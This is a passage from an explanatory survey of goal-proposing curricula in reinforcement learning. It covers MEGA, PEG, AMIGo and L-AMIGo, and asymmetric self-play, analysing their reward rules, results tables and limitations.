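On longer tasks, spreading goals evenly was slow. Most of the explored area lies well inside its boundary, so most evenly spread goals are places the solver can already reach. Pitis and colleagues argue that the whole record of places reached should be diverse, but the goals don't need to be, because hindsight replay lets the solver learn about any goal from any stored experience. Their method, MEGA, draws 100 previously reached goals, discards those that the solver seems unlikely to reach, and picks the remaining goal with the lowest density. On arrival, the solver acts more randomly, which may lead it to new places.

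Suppose the 100 attempts in the three-state example have ended in the three states 70, 20 and 10 times, and the solver reaches every goal from now on. MEGA would send the solver to the third state until that state had 20 visits, then split attempts between the second and third. After 110 more attempts, each state would have 70 visits. Spreading the same 110 attempts evenly would still leave the states with about 0.51, 0.27 and 0.22 of all visits.

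Pitis and colleagues tested both rules with the same underlying learner on two mazes and two robot-arm tasks. The learner did not solve the point maze within a million steps using evenly spread goals, their stand-in for Skew-Fit, but solved it in a small fraction of that using MEGA. In the ant maze, besides MEGA, only a rule adapted from Goal GAN succeeded, which picks goals of intermediate difficulty. That maze is a single bent corridor, so the goals at the edge of the ant's ability are also the ones it has rarely visited. In the point maze, which has branches, the same rule explored far in a few directions and neglected nearer places where new paths began. They ran each method with three seeds.

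In a block-stacking task with an unbounded goal space, MEGA's performance began to deteriorate after about 5 million steps, because the table had no walls and the proposer had started to choose goals off the table. Pitis and colleagues note that an unconstrained agent of this kind may start to set unsafe goals. Performance remained stable in a variant that gradually switched to the goals people wanted once the solver's experience overlapped with them.

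A goal space also becomes harder to cover as it gains dimensions. If it is ten cells wide in each direction, it has 100 cells in two dimensions and a million in six. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that MEGA and other undirected methods eventually solved two-dimensional mazes but consistently failed above three dimensions. Their target-directed method, DISCOVER, worked in up to six. When the goal space had no boundary, as with a robot arm pushing a cube, attempting the final goal every time beat some of the undirected methods, which had explored irrelevant regions.

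### Rare goals that the solver can't use

A rarely visited state can also be a poor goal because the solver fails on the way there, usually somewhere familiar, or because it arrives and finds a dead end. *Variational Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2023) addresses this by choosing goals about which several learned estimates of future reward disagree. It gives conditions under which this raises entropy at least as fast as the uniform goals that Skew-Fit aims for, mainly that the solver is accurate and that the estimates disagree most in rarely visited places.

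In *Planning Goals for Exploration*, Hu, Chang and colleagues (2023) judge a goal by what happens when the solver attempts it. Their method, PEG, trains a simulator from experience, runs the current policy towards each candidate goal in that simulator, and estimates how much the solver could discover from where the policy ends up. PEG uses goals only to steer the solver, so the best goal can be one that no solver could reach. In an ant maze, PEG sometimes chose points inside a wall because trying to reach them took the ant somewhere useful. PEG beat versions of Skew-Fit and MEGA built on the same learner in all four environments, with ten seeds each. On the hardest task, stacking three blocks, it succeeded about 30% of the time and the others almost never did. Halfway through training in the ant maze, Skew-Fit had set no goals in the furthest part of the maze.

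The method of Yang and colleagues is simpler. It scores each previously visited goal by

reachability ÷ number of visits.

Reachability is a learned value between 0 and 1 that falls as the solver needs more time to reach the goal, and it is 0 for a goal the solver can't reach. Because reachability is multiplied by novelty, an unreachable goal scores 0 however novel it is. In two grid worlds with places that were sometimes out of reach, this method selected unreachable goals about an eighth as often as novelty alone did. The solver also drops a goal partway through an attempt if its estimated reachability falls. However, Yang and colleagues warn that visit counts are uninformative when states are images, since almost every image is unique. Skew-Fit's learned densities did work on images, but only in scenes with one arm and one object to move, which a few numbers can describe.

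The contrastive learner explored with a single hard goal instead of diverse ones, and *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) offers a possible explanation for how this worked. Such a learner rates states by how similar their learned representations are to the goal's. When it visits an area and doesn't find the goal, the area's representation moves away from the goal's, so the learner goes elsewhere next time. Random goals disrupted this process by sending the learner back to areas it had already searched.

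### Rare and wanted

Practising all states evenly makes sense if any of them might turn out to be the user's goal, but designers usually know more than that about which goals are likely. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) used the same idea as Skew-Fit, weighting past states by a negative power of their density, to train a four-legged robot in simulation before running it on real hardware. As they favoured rare velocities more strongly, both the entropy and the later scores on walking tasks rose, with the clearest gains at high speed.

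They achieved this by building many of their own aims into the system. They chose the space in which to measure rarity, which for walking was two components of velocity. They added a separate reward term to discourage unnatural movements such as dragging the feet. They also discarded every state in which the robot tilted by more than 21.5 degrees, because a falling robot reaches unusual velocities that would score as valuable discoveries under a density model. When the task was to hold the body at a given angle, favouring rare states made the robot better at extreme angles and worse at small ones. Exploration still sometimes reached extreme positions that were useless for any task.

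Singh, Saket and Raghuveer (2025), in *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning*, change the objective so that it counts diversity only among states that earn a reward. They point out that exploration bonuses spread visits over every neglected state, rewarded or not. Their solver maximises the sum of d(s) − d(s)²/2 over the rewarded states, where d(s) is the share of time it spends in state *s*, with later steps counting for less. The squared term makes each further visit to the same state worth less than the one before, so the solver does best by dividing its time equally among all the rewarded states, and it gains nothing from visiting the rest. The method doesn't need a list of rewarded states in advance, but it does need a test for whether the solver has reached one.

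## How AMIGo rewards a teacher for goals that take effort

AMIGo, short for "adversarially motivated intrinsic goals", trains a solver for one task and uses proposed goals as practice, whereas Goal GAN and Skew-Fit train a solver to reach many goals. Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues designed it in *Learning with AMIGo* (2020) for tasks in which random behaviour almost never earns the reward. The proposer, or *teacher*, rates a goal by how many steps the solver, or *student*, needs to reach it.

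The test bed was MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds that generates a new layout for every episode. Each tile holds at most one object, such as a wall, a door, a key, a ball or a chest. At the start of an episode, the teacher sees the whole grid and chooses one tile. The student must change what is on that tile before time runs out, for example by stepping onto it, picking up a key or opening a door. As soon as the student succeeds, the teacher chooses another tile.

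The goal is only a pair of coordinates, but reaching it can take several steps. To reach the corner of a locked room, for example, the student has to find the right key, carry it to the door and unlock it. The teacher sees the current grid, so it can fit its goals to the layout, which Goal GAN's generator can't do.

The designers want the student to do one thing in each world, which is to get to a particular ball. For this it earns a *task reward* of

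1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit),

or 0 if it never gets there. It earns a reward of the same form for each of the teacher's tiles, so in both cases it does best by being quick.

### The threshold

The teacher's reward depends on a threshold, t*:

- +0.7 if the student reaches the goal in t* steps or more;
- −0.3 if the student reaches it sooner, or never.

Suppose t* is 5. The teacher's reward is −0.3 if the student reaches the proposed tile in 3 steps or never reaches it, and +0.7 if the student takes 8 steps to reach it. If t* later rises to 9, the reward for the 8-step tile becomes −0.3.

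Let *p* be the chance of a slow success, meaning that the student reaches the tile but needs at least t* steps. The teacher's average reward for naming that tile is

0.7p − 0.3(1 − p) = p − 0.3,

so a tile pays on average only if *p* is above 0.3. At a *p* of 0.2 the teacher loses 0.1 per attempt, and at 0.8 it gains 0.5.

The teacher's average reward keeps rising until *p* reaches 1, so AMIGo's teacher earns most from goals that the student always reaches, provided they take long enough. Goal GAN's filter drops goals that the solver always reaches and favours those it reaches about half the time. In AMIGo, the student's reward for speed pushes the teacher towards harder goals. With practice the student reaches the same tile in fewer steps, and once the number of steps falls below the threshold, the teacher loses 0.3 for proposing that tile. Campero and colleagues call this "constructively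 adversarial", since the teacher gains from slow successes and the student from fast ones, but neither gains from an impossible goal.

A step count doesn't distinguish a distant goal from an unskilled student. A beginner may wander for eight steps before it reaches a tile two steps away, so at first the teacher can be well rewarded for proposing nearby tiles.

In early experiments a fixed threshold was enough to produce harder and harder goals, but the right value depended on the size and complexity of the world. Campero and colleagues therefore raise the threshold, t*, by 1 whenever the student takes more than t* steps to reach a goal ten times in a row. In MiniGrid the threshold starts at 7 and stops at 100, according to a follow-up by Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, so reaching the maximum takes at least 930 of these slow successes.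 The threshold rises mainly once slow successes have become reliable. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of being a slow success, all ten attempts in a given run will be slow successes about once in a thousand times; if the chance is 90%, this happens about one time in three.

The teacher also receives the task reward whenever the student reaches the ball, whichever tile the teacher had named. It gets a further bonus if the tile it named holds something different when the next episode begins, whether or not the student caused the change. A tile with a key on it is more likely to change between layouts than an empty one, so the bonus draws the teacher towards objects. A separate term in its training favours varied choices.

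### One training run

Campero and colleagues traced a run on their hardest task. At first the student could barely reach anything, and the teacher learned to name tiles close to it. Once the student reached these quickly, the teacher's reward dropped, so the teacher had to try tiles further away. For a while, the goals were demanding but within reach. When the student mastered these too, the teacher's reward fell again, and the goals became so difficult that the student mostly failed and had to improve.

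The teacher first proposed nearby tiles, then tiles that required the student to cross rooms and open doors, and later ones that required it to move obstacles and handle objects. It often proposed these later goals before the student had earned any task reward. Nothing in the teacher's training specified that doors or obstacles were important, although the bonus for changing tiles indirectly encouraged goals that involved them.

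### Results on six tasks

The six test tasks come from two families. In the key corridors, the ball is in a locked room and the key is somewhere else. In the obstructed mazes, keys may be hidden in boxes and other objects may block the doors. The large maze usually requires the student to open a door, find a key of the right colour in a box, use it to unlock another door, and then go to the ball. The table gives the task reward at the end of training, averaged over five random seeds. All the methods except self-play use the same kind of reinforcement-learning algorithm.

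| Method | What earns extra reward | Small corridor | Small maze | Medium maze | Medium corridor | Large corridor | Large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIGo | Reaching the teacher's tiles | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| RND | Novel states, judged by a network's prediction error | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| RIDE | Actions that change the state a lot | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
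| Count | Rarely visited states | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ICM | Results of actions that are hard to predict | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-play | Goals set by a second policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IMPALA | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AMIGo did about as well as RND and RIDE on the three easier tasks. It did better than every other method on the three hardest, but not reliably. Its score of 0.17 on the large maze comes from one successful run in five. The score of 0.54 on the medium corridor has a standard deviation of 0.45, about what three successes and two complete failures would give.

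Campero and colleagues gave the exploration bonuses one advantage by trying each with full and partial views of the grid and reporting the best result for each task. With the full view, which AMIGo used, the bonus methods earned almost no reward. One reason is that every new layout looks novel when the whole grid is visible, so a novelty bonus no longer distinguishes useful behaviour from useless. AMIGo had a different advantage, because its settings came from a much wider search. Campero and colleagues assumed that IMPALA would score zero on the four harder tasks because it had already failed on the two easiest.

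The result for self-play is harder to interpret. Campero and colleagues ran the original code, using the version in which a second policy goes somewhere and the learner has to get back to the start. It learned in two simpler worlds, an empty room and a smaller key corridor, so the code was working. They object that self-play needs two policies acting in the world, needs an environment that the program can reset or the learner can reverse, and can only set goals that a policy has already reached. AMIGo's teacher never acts and can choose any tile as a goal, including impossible ones such as a stretch of solid wall, so it has to learn from the penalties which tiles to avoid. Failure on six tasks from one collection of grid worlds is not much evidence against self-play in general, and the table has no results for Goal GAN or Skew-Fit.

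### Removing parts of the teacher's reward

Campero and colleagues also changed the teacher's reward in five ways and recorded how many steps the student took to reach its final level of task reward. The table gives these counts in millions, and a dash means the student never learned to earn any task reward.

| Version | Small corridor | Small maze | Medium maze | Medium corridor | Large corridor | Large maze |
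|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AMIGo | 7 | 8 | 320 | 140 | 300 | 370 |
| No task reward for the teacher | 240 | 50 | – | – | – | – |
| No bonus for tiles that change between episodes | 400 | 37 | – | – | – | – |
| Extra bonus for novel goals | 15 | 20 | 350 | 100 | 370 | – |
| Bell-shaped teacher reward | 320 | 60 | – | – | – | – |
| Linear-exponential teacher reward | – | – | – | – | – | – |

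In the second row, the student still received the task reward but the teacher did not. The system solved none of the four harder tasks and took far longer on the two easy ones. The failure on the medium maze is more informative than the one on the large maze, because full AMIGo scored 0.83 on the medium maze with little variation between runs. The full system solved the large maze in only one of five runs, so a failure there means little.

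Campero and colleagues share the task reward with the teacher because, they say, it might otherwise have to draw a competent student away from the task. Suppose the student has learned to go straight to the ball. If the teacher picks the ball's tile as the goal, the student reaches it too quickly and the teacher loses 0.3. If the teacher picks another tile, the student may take the ball first, which ends the episode with the teacher's goal unmet and also loses the teacher 0.3. Without the task reward, the teacher does best by picking tiles that keep the student busy elsewhere, which works against the designers' purpose. The task reward can be as high as 1, enough to outweigh the penalty.

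This also suggests that sharing the task reward with the teacher matters only after the student first reaches the ball. Before then there is no task reward to share, so the teacher's early goals must be the same with or without sharing. Once the student has succeeded a few times by luck, the teacher's goals can either help it succeed reliably or lead it elsewhere.

The student has a similar conflict, and sharing the reward with the teacher doesn't remove it. The student gets a new tile each time it reaches one, so reaching three tiles quickly can earn it nearly 3 before discounting, while the ball earns at most 1 and ends the episode. *BeBold* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) criticises AMIGo on these grounds. AMIGo's extra reward never fades, so the final policy may not be the one that earns the most task reward.

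Removing the bonus for changing tiles hurt AMIGo as much as removing the task reward. Without the bonus, the system could not solve four of the six tasks in the tests by Campero and colleagues, although they describe it as not essential because it might not be useful in every domain. The bonus alone was not enough to solve even the easier tasks. It appears to supply information that the threshold does not. For example, a distant empty tile and a tile with a key may take the same number of steps to reach, but only reaching the key helps to open the door.

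The last two rows replace the sharp threshold with smoother rewards. In the bell-shaped version, the teacher gets −1 for a goal that the student never reaches. Otherwise it gets

1 − (t − t*)² ÷ 2σ²,

where *t* is the number of steps taken and σ sets the width of the curve. In the linear-exponential version, the reward rises in proportion to *t* up to the threshold and then decays. One might expect smoother rewards to help, since they tell the teacher how close it came. Instead the teacher often settled on goals that earned it a mediocre reward and did nothing for the task. The linear version shows how this could happen. With t* at 5, a tile that takes 3 steps earns 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, where the original rule would charge the teacher 0.3. The teacher can live on easy goals indefinitely, and as long as it does, the student never produces the ten slow successes that would raise the threshold.

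### A simpler rival

BeBold overtook AMIGo later the same year without using a teacher or goals. Its agent earns a bonus for stepping from a familiar state into an unfamiliar one, but only on its first visit in each episode. Zhang and colleagues report that BeBold solved the 12 hardest MiniGrid tasks within 120 million steps, with four seeds each. It needed about 40 million steps on the large corridor, where AMIGo had needed 300 million. In their own runs, AMIGo scored 0.89 on the small corridor and zero on the medium and large ones, but they stopped it at 120 million steps, before it had learned those two tasks in the original experiments.

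The order changed when Mu and colleagues reran both methods, with BeBold replaced by NovelD, a later version from the same team. They summarised each set of runs by the average of its middle half. AMIGo scored 0.92 on the large corridor, where NovelD scored 0, but only 0.17 on the large maze, where NovelD scored 0.91. AMIGo also scored only 0.18 on the small maze, which it had solved easily in the original paper. The two studies differ in how they summarise runs and in what the student can see, which in the rerun was only a 7 by 7 window of tiles around itself. Still, the results changed so much that the exact ranking of these methods deserves little trust.

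### Goals in words

Many worthwhile goals are hard to describe as a tile. In NetHack, a dungeon game played on a much larger grid, an agent may need to pick up a wand, aim it at a minotaur and fire, which no pair of coordinates can express. Mu and colleagues therefore built L-AMIGo, in which the teacher's goals are phrases. The environment comes with an annotator that emits a short message when something happens, such as "open the red door" or "you kill the minotaur!". The student reaches its goal when the message matches the teacher's phrase. The messages are always true, but most are irrelevant. MiniGrid has 652 possible messages, and each task needs only 6 to 12.

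The teacher starts without any phrases and adds each new message to its list when the student first triggers it. It then has to avoid phrases that make no sense in the current world, such as opening a red door where every door is blue. L-AMIGo gives this job to a separate network:

probability of choosing a phrase ∝ chance that it is achievable here × preference of the teacher's policy.

SVGG, the successor to Goal GAN described earlier, similarly treats a goal's validity separately from its difficulty. L-AMIGo's policy network learns from the same rewards of +0.7 and −0.3. The other network, the *grounding network*, learns to predict from the starting state the first message that the student will trigger. It treats every other known phrase as a negative example, so it mislabels achievable phrases that come later in the episode.

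Mu and colleagues compared the two systems on 13 tasks, with five runs each. The tasks were the six from the AMIGo paper and seven from MiniHack, a set of small challenges built on NetHack. Overall, L-AMIGo scored 0.84 and AMIGo 0.57. On the large maze, L-AMIGo scored 0.88 and AMIGo 0.17. On the harder version of the minotaur task, L-AMIGo scored 0.85 and AMIGo 0, though L-AMIGo's runs varied so much that its confidence interval reaches 0. The two systems showed no difference on several tasks, and neither made real progress on the largest MiniHack map.

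The threshold contributed little to the MiniHack results. Mu and colleagues found high difficulty less important in that game, so they started t* at 1 and capped it at 2. With t* this low, the teacher earns 0.7 for almost any phrase the student triggers. Some selection among phrases was still necessary. When the student received a fixed reward for every message, it did worse than with no extra reward, because it kept walking into the nearest wall or going to the nearest door to trigger the message.

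Mu and colleagues tested whether the wording mattered by replacing each phrase with an arbitrary number, which hid from the networks the similarity between phrases such as "go to the red door" and "go to the yellow door". The system still performed fairly well, and they conclude that the main benefit of language is to group many different states under one description. This is consistent with the results for their language version of NovelD, which did not perform significantly worse with the words hidden. The conclusion fits L-AMIGo less well, because hiding the words lowered its performance by 0.20, most of its 0.27 lead over AMIGo.

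Phrases also make the curriculum readable. In the medium corridor, the teacher began with opening any door, went on to doors of particular colours, then to picking up the key and putting it down in various places, and ended with picking up the ball. In the minotaur task, it first set useless goals, such as finding staircases and slings, and for a while had the student throw stones at the minotaur, which doesn't work. It turned to the wand only later. The system's main limits are that somebody has to supply the annotator and that the student has to match a phrase word for word. Exact matching would not work in the full game of NetHack, where the number of possible messages is unbounded and many of them mean the same thing.

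### Later teachers

*Words as Beacons* (2024) points out that AMIGo and L-AMIGo must train their teacher from scratch alongside the student, and proposes using a language model as the teacher for MiniGrid instead. Other successors keep a learned teacher but change its reward. *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) makes the game zero-sum, so the teacher gains whatever the student loses. This is meant to keep the teacher finding tasks just beyond the student's ability, but the paper acknowledges that simple teachers offer no guarantee of this. In a plain zero-sum game, the teacher does best by setting an impossible task. AMIGo penalizes the teacher for unreached goals to prevent this.

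ULEE, the 2026 method described earlier, needs no such penalty, because its search policy can only propose states it has visited and a separate filter discards the ones that are too hard. The adversarial search still helped the solver. When Pappalardo replaced the search policy with random movement, the solver improved a little over its first episodes in a new world and then stagnated, while with the full method its average reward rose up to threefold over 30 episodes. ULEE trains without a task reward, so its proposer can't draw the solver away from the designers' task as AMIGo's might, but nothing steers training towards a particular task either.

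The threshold's other weakness is that it measures how hard a goal is, not what the goal leads to. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) address this problem in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*; Rocktäschel also worked on AMIGo. The paper shows that choosing the task with the most immediate progress is the best policy if all tasks matter equally and practice on one task affects neither the others nor what the learner can learn later. A curriculum is useful largely because these conditions rarely hold.

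Their remedy is to ask a language model, once and before training starts, which tasks would help with which others. The program turns the answers into a score for each task's *downstream potential*, counting only benefits to tasks that the learner has not yet solved. It then sets the priority of a task by

size of recent change in success × (importance of the task + α × downstream potential),

where α sets how much the second term counts. Smaller shares of practice go to random tasks and to tasks that the learner seems ready to start on, again going by the language model's advice.

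Pappalardo and colleagues tested this on 256 goals in the survival game Craftax, with five seeds. After about 1.5 billion steps, the learner succeeded 79% of the time when the only target was placing a furnace, 44% when it was reaching the dungeon, and 17% when it was collecting 64 pieces of wood. A curriculum based on learning progress alone gave 0%, 2% and 0%, and practising only the target gave 0% in every case. Aiming for intermediate difficulty also failed completely on the furnace and the wood. The learning-progress curriculum was at a disadvantage because only the target counted, so it had no signal to guide the choice of goals until the learner first made progress on that target.

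When all 256 goals counted equally, the advice made learning slightly faster at first but hardly changed the final result. The advice helped more when the learner could use skills it had practised for other goals, raising average success from 25.5% to 31.3%. The advice did not have to be entirely accurate. Some runs still succeeded when the task labels in the language model's graph were shuffled at random, but in those runs the shuffled graph happened to give a high value to a task that was a real step towards the goal, such as getting a wooden pickaxe on the way to a furnace.

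## How asymmetric self-play sets a goal by reaching it first

Unlike AMIGo's teacher, which can propose impossible goals, the proposer in *asymmetric self-play* has to reach a state before that state becomes a goal. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method with two players, Alice (the proposer) and Bob (the solver), and most later work keeps those names.

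### The game and its rewards

Alice and Bob are two policies that take turns controlling the same agent. Alice acts for a while and then chooses a stop action, which hands control to Bob. In the *reverse* version, Bob has to return the world to the state Alice started from. This works only in worlds that are reversible or nearly so. In the *repeat* version, the program resets the world to Alice's starting state, and Bob has to reach the state she stopped in. This works only in worlds that the program can reset.

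SAGG-RIAC needed a goal space it could divide into regions and sample from. Self-play doesn't need one, because Alice sets the goal by acting. People still have to write the test for success, however. In an experiment with a swimming worm, for example, Bob succeeded if he finished within 0.3 units of where Alice had stopped.

Both rewards depend only on time:

Bob's reward = −γ t_B

Alice's reward = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

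Here t_A is the number of steps Alice takes before she stops, t_B is the number Bob takes, and γ is a scaling factor. Alice and Bob share a limit on the total number of steps. If Bob fails, t_B equals the number of steps Alice left him. With a limit of 30 steps and γ set to 1, the rewards are as follows.

| Alice's steps | Bob's attempt | t_B | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
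| 4 | Succeeds in 4 steps | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| 4 | Succeeds in 10 steps | 10 | 6 | −10 |
| 4 | Fails | 26 | 22 | −26 |
| 14 | Fails | 16 | 2 | −16 |

When Bob fails, Alice's reward is 30 − 2t_A. Each extra step she takes lowers her reward by two, because it adds one to her own time and takes one away from Bob's. So among the tasks Bob can't do, the shortest gives her the largest reward. Once Bob can do that task as fast as she can, her reward for it is zero, and she has to find a slightly harder one. AMIGo needs a threshold that rises during training to get this effect, whereas here Bob's time is compared with Alice's own.

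Self-play is usually meant to prepare Bob for a separate *target task*, such as reaching a flag in a maze. Training therefore mixes self-play episodes with target-task episodes, in which Alice does not act and Bob receives zeros in place of a goal.

### The equilibrium argument and its limits

Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that, under some simplifying assumptions, self-play trains Bob to get from any state to any other in the fewest possible steps. The world must have a finite number of states and deterministic actions, and episodes must be able to start in any state. Each policy must be a table with a separate entry for every pair of current and target states. The argument applies to the repeat version of the game, and to the reverse version if the world is perfectly reversible.

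Suppose that Alice and Bob have reached an equilibrium, so that neither could earn more by changing policy while the other stayed the same. The argument then has three steps:

1. Alice earns nothing. If she earned something on a task, Bob would be taking longer over it than she did. He could do better by switching to the fastest route, so this would not be an equilibrium.
2. Suppose Bob is slower than he could be between some pair of states. If Alice ever sets that task, he could again do better by switching to the fastest route.
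3. If Alice never sets that task, she could start to set it and take the fastest route herself. She would beat Bob and earn a reward, which step 1 has ruled out.

So Bob can't be slower than necessary between any two states.

The argument leaves out the time limit. With a limit of 30 steps, Alice earns nothing from a task that takes her 15 steps or more, even if Bob fails it every time. She would have no reason to set such tasks, and Bob could stay bad at them.

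Sukhbaatar and colleagues themselves give counterexamples to the argument. In step 3, Alice switches at once to a task that her current policy never sets. Real learning algorithms change a policy in small steps, based on actions the policy already tries, so they may never find that task. The argument then guarantees at most that Bob is fast on the tasks Alice sometimes sets. It guarantees nothing if the policies are neural networks instead of tables.

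Irreversible worlds can limit what Bob practices, even if the policies can change freely. For example, a bank might take the agent 2 steps to slide down but 12 to climb. In the reverse game, Alice gets a reward of 10 for sliding down it, even if Bob climbs it perfectly. If every other task gives her less, she does best by setting this one every time, and Bob practices nothing else.

Alice's reward also gives her no reason to vary her tasks. Her average reward is highest if she always sets the task that earns her the most reward, but the researchers want Bob to practise many different tasks. (Skew-Fit, by contrast, makes diversity the proposer's objective.) In the swimming worm experiment, Alice had a preferred direction, so she mostly taught Bob to swim that way, although the researchers wanted him to learn to get from anywhere to anywhere. They suggest training several Alices and penalising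 them if their policies are too similar, but they did not test this.

### Practice that helps and practice that hurts

Bob can practice thoroughly but on the wrong things for the target task. Sukhbaatar and colleagues studied this in a small maze with a light switch, a key switch and a wall with a door. When the light is off, the agent can see only the light switch. In the target task, the agent always starts in the dark with the door closed. It has to turn on the light, use the key switch to open the door, and reach a flag on the other side. In self-play there is no flag, and Alice can change whatever she likes.

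When half of the self-play episodes began in the dark, the agent learned the target task much faster with the repeat game than by practising that task alone. In one run, Alice at first used no objects before handing over, then one, and later two and three. When Alice acted at random, she never used more than one.

The researchers then varied how often self-play began in the dark. At 30%, the reverse game worked well and the repeat game did poorly. The light was usually on when Alice started, so she learned to turn it off. Bob then had to turn it back on to restore the original state, and turning on the light is also the first step of the target task. In the repeat game, Bob started in the same lit maze as Alice and had little practice finding the switch in the dark.

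If self-play usually began in the dark, Bob's job in the reverse game was to leave the maze dark. This biased him against turning on the light, which made the target task especially hard. The published results probably understate the harm, because they count a run that never learned the target task as if self-play had no effect on learning speed.

Alice's reward followed the same formula throughout. A goal was an arrangement of the maze, and her objective was to make Bob take longer than she did. The researchers wanted Bob to reach the flag. Whether Alice's goals served that purpose depended on the version of the game and the starting state of the light, both of which the researchers had chosen.

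### Results on four other tasks

Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried the method on four more tasks, with ten runs each.

| Task | What the learner has to do | Result with self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Go from one of 25 positions in a row to another, and stop there | Much faster than ordinary training, and about as good as a bonus for rarely visited positions |
| Mountain Car | Rock a car back and forth until it climbs out of a valley | About level with two established exploration methods, VIME and SimHash; the same algorithm without self-play never solved it |
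| SwimmerGather | Steer a jointed worm towards green apples and away from red bombs | Earned reward sooner than VIME and SimHash, and finished about level with SimHash |
| StarCraft | Mine minerals, build barracks and train marines, with no enemy present | Much faster than ordinary training, with a higher final score than a bonus for rarely visited game states |

The hallway also shows why Alice has to learn. A random Alice gave Bob useful easy tasks at first, but she seldom went far, so he got little practice at long trips and ended up performing much worse than he did with an Alice that learned.

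These comparisons count only the episodes of the target task and leave out self-play. Sukhbaatar and colleagues justify this on the grounds that self-play uses no reward from the environment. Studies of learning from partly labelled data similarly count only the labels. Leaving out self-play makes little difference in Mountain Car, where it was 1% of training, but matters more in one version of SwimmerGather, where it made up 75% of the steps. Counting every step there would make training four times as long.

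Self-play also resembled the target task more closely in some experiments than in others. In StarCraft, Bob had to end with at least as many minerals, buildings and units as Alice had, including marines, which is close to the target task. The worm encountered no apples or bombs in self-play, so it could learn only to swim there.

### Is the game unstable?

According to Sukhbaatar and colleagues, an early version of the Goal GAN paper, by David Held, Carlos Florensa and others, suggested that self-play was inherently unstable. They replied in a footnote that the analysis relied on a sudden jump in Bob's ability relative to Alice's, which was unlikely in practice. The published version, by Florensa and colleagues, refers readers to *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Florensa, Held and three others, for a study of self-play's limitations.

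That study uses self-play to find good starting points for reaching one fixed goal. Alice begins at the goal and moves away, and Bob has to get back to it. To isolate the problem, the researchers programmed an artificial Bob that could always return from within a certain distance of the goal, at a fixed speed, and never from further away. Within ten rounds of training, Alice learned to stop just outside Bob's range, where her reward is highest. She always stopped in the same small area, although other points at that distance would have earned her the same reward.

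The researchers then extended Bob's range by hand. Bob could now return from Alice's usual stopping place faster than she had reached it, which reduced her reward to zero. Small changes to her route also earned zero, so the learning algorithm had no signal for which way to change her policy, and she kept stopping in the same place.

The reply in the footnote is right about this demonstration, since the jump was artificial. But *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* also reports an experiment in which Bob learned in the ordinary way, with a point as the agent in a G-shaped maze. Self-play learned faster than training from random starting positions, but it got stuck and never learned to reach the goal from more than 40% of the starting positions. The researchers observed that Bob sometimes improved faster than Alice, which again left her without a reward.

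The trouble in the maze came partly from the form of Alice's policy. She drew each movement from a single bell curve, which can centre on only one direction at a time. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had divided each movement into five or nine levels, so their Alice could keep choosing among several directions. With the worm, she still came to prefer one direction, but the places where she stopped changed as Bob learned to reach them, so she was not stuck in the way the demonstration describes. Alice often seems to settle on a narrow range of tasks, and whether she gets stuck there seems to depend on how her policy works and how quickly Bob improves.

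### OpenAI's robot arm

For Sukhbaatar and colleagues, self-play was a supplement to practice on a target task. Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric Self-Play for Automatic Goal Discovery in Robotic Manipulation*, trained Bob on self-play alone. They worked at OpenAI and wanted a single policy that could rearrange objects on a table in any way a person might ask. Each episode of their game goes like this:

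1. The program places objects at random on a simulated table and gives Alice and Bob a copy each.
2. Alice moves a robot arm for a fixed number of steps, 100 in the experiments with blocks. The arrangement she leaves behind is the goal. If no object has moved, or one has fallen off the table, the goal is invalid and the episode ends.
3. Bob tries to produce the same arrangement in his copy. Every object has to be within 4 centimetres of its place and turned to within about 11 degrees of the right angle.
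4. Alice sets another goal, up to five in all. If Bob fails one, he misses his remaining turns and the program counts them as failures, but Alice continues.

Later goals can build on earlier ones, so Alice might stack two blocks and then add a third. Bob's policy has a memory, so several attempts in one episode let him learn how the objects behave.

Alice gets 1 point for a valid goal and 5 more if Bob fails. She loses 3 points if an object lies outside the allowed area, which is the space within the gripper's reach and the camera's view.

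| Alice's goal | Bob succeeds | Bob fails |
|---|---|---|
| All objects in the allowed area | 1 | 6 |
| An object outside the area, but still on the table | −2 | 3 |
| Invalid | 0 (no attempt) | 0 (no attempt) |

The penalty discourages goals outside the area without ruling them out. Alice earns 3 for such a goal if Bob fails it, which is more than the 1 she earns for an allowed goal that he solves. If *p* is the chance that Bob fails a particular allowed goal and *q* the chance that he fails a particular goal outside the area, the second pays better when

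5q − 2 > 5p + 1,

that is, when *q* exceeds *p* by more than 0.6. This could happen once Bob has mastered most of the allowed area and still does badly outside it.

Alice also earns more if she beats Bob early. She earns 5 × 6 = 30 if he fails the first of five allowed goals, but only 4 × 1 + 6 = 10 if he fails just the last.

The reward no longer depends on Alice's time, as it did in the original game, where this limited the difficulty of her goals. Alice must still reach each goal herself within a fixed number of steps, which limits the goals she can set. When Plappert and colleagues put the time-based reward back, performance was very similar.

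Bob gets 1 point for each object he puts in place, loses that point if he moves the object away, and gets 5 more points when every object is in place. In 20% of games, one player faces an earlier version of the other, which makes training more stable and keeps both players able to handle old opponents.

### Learning from Alice's solution

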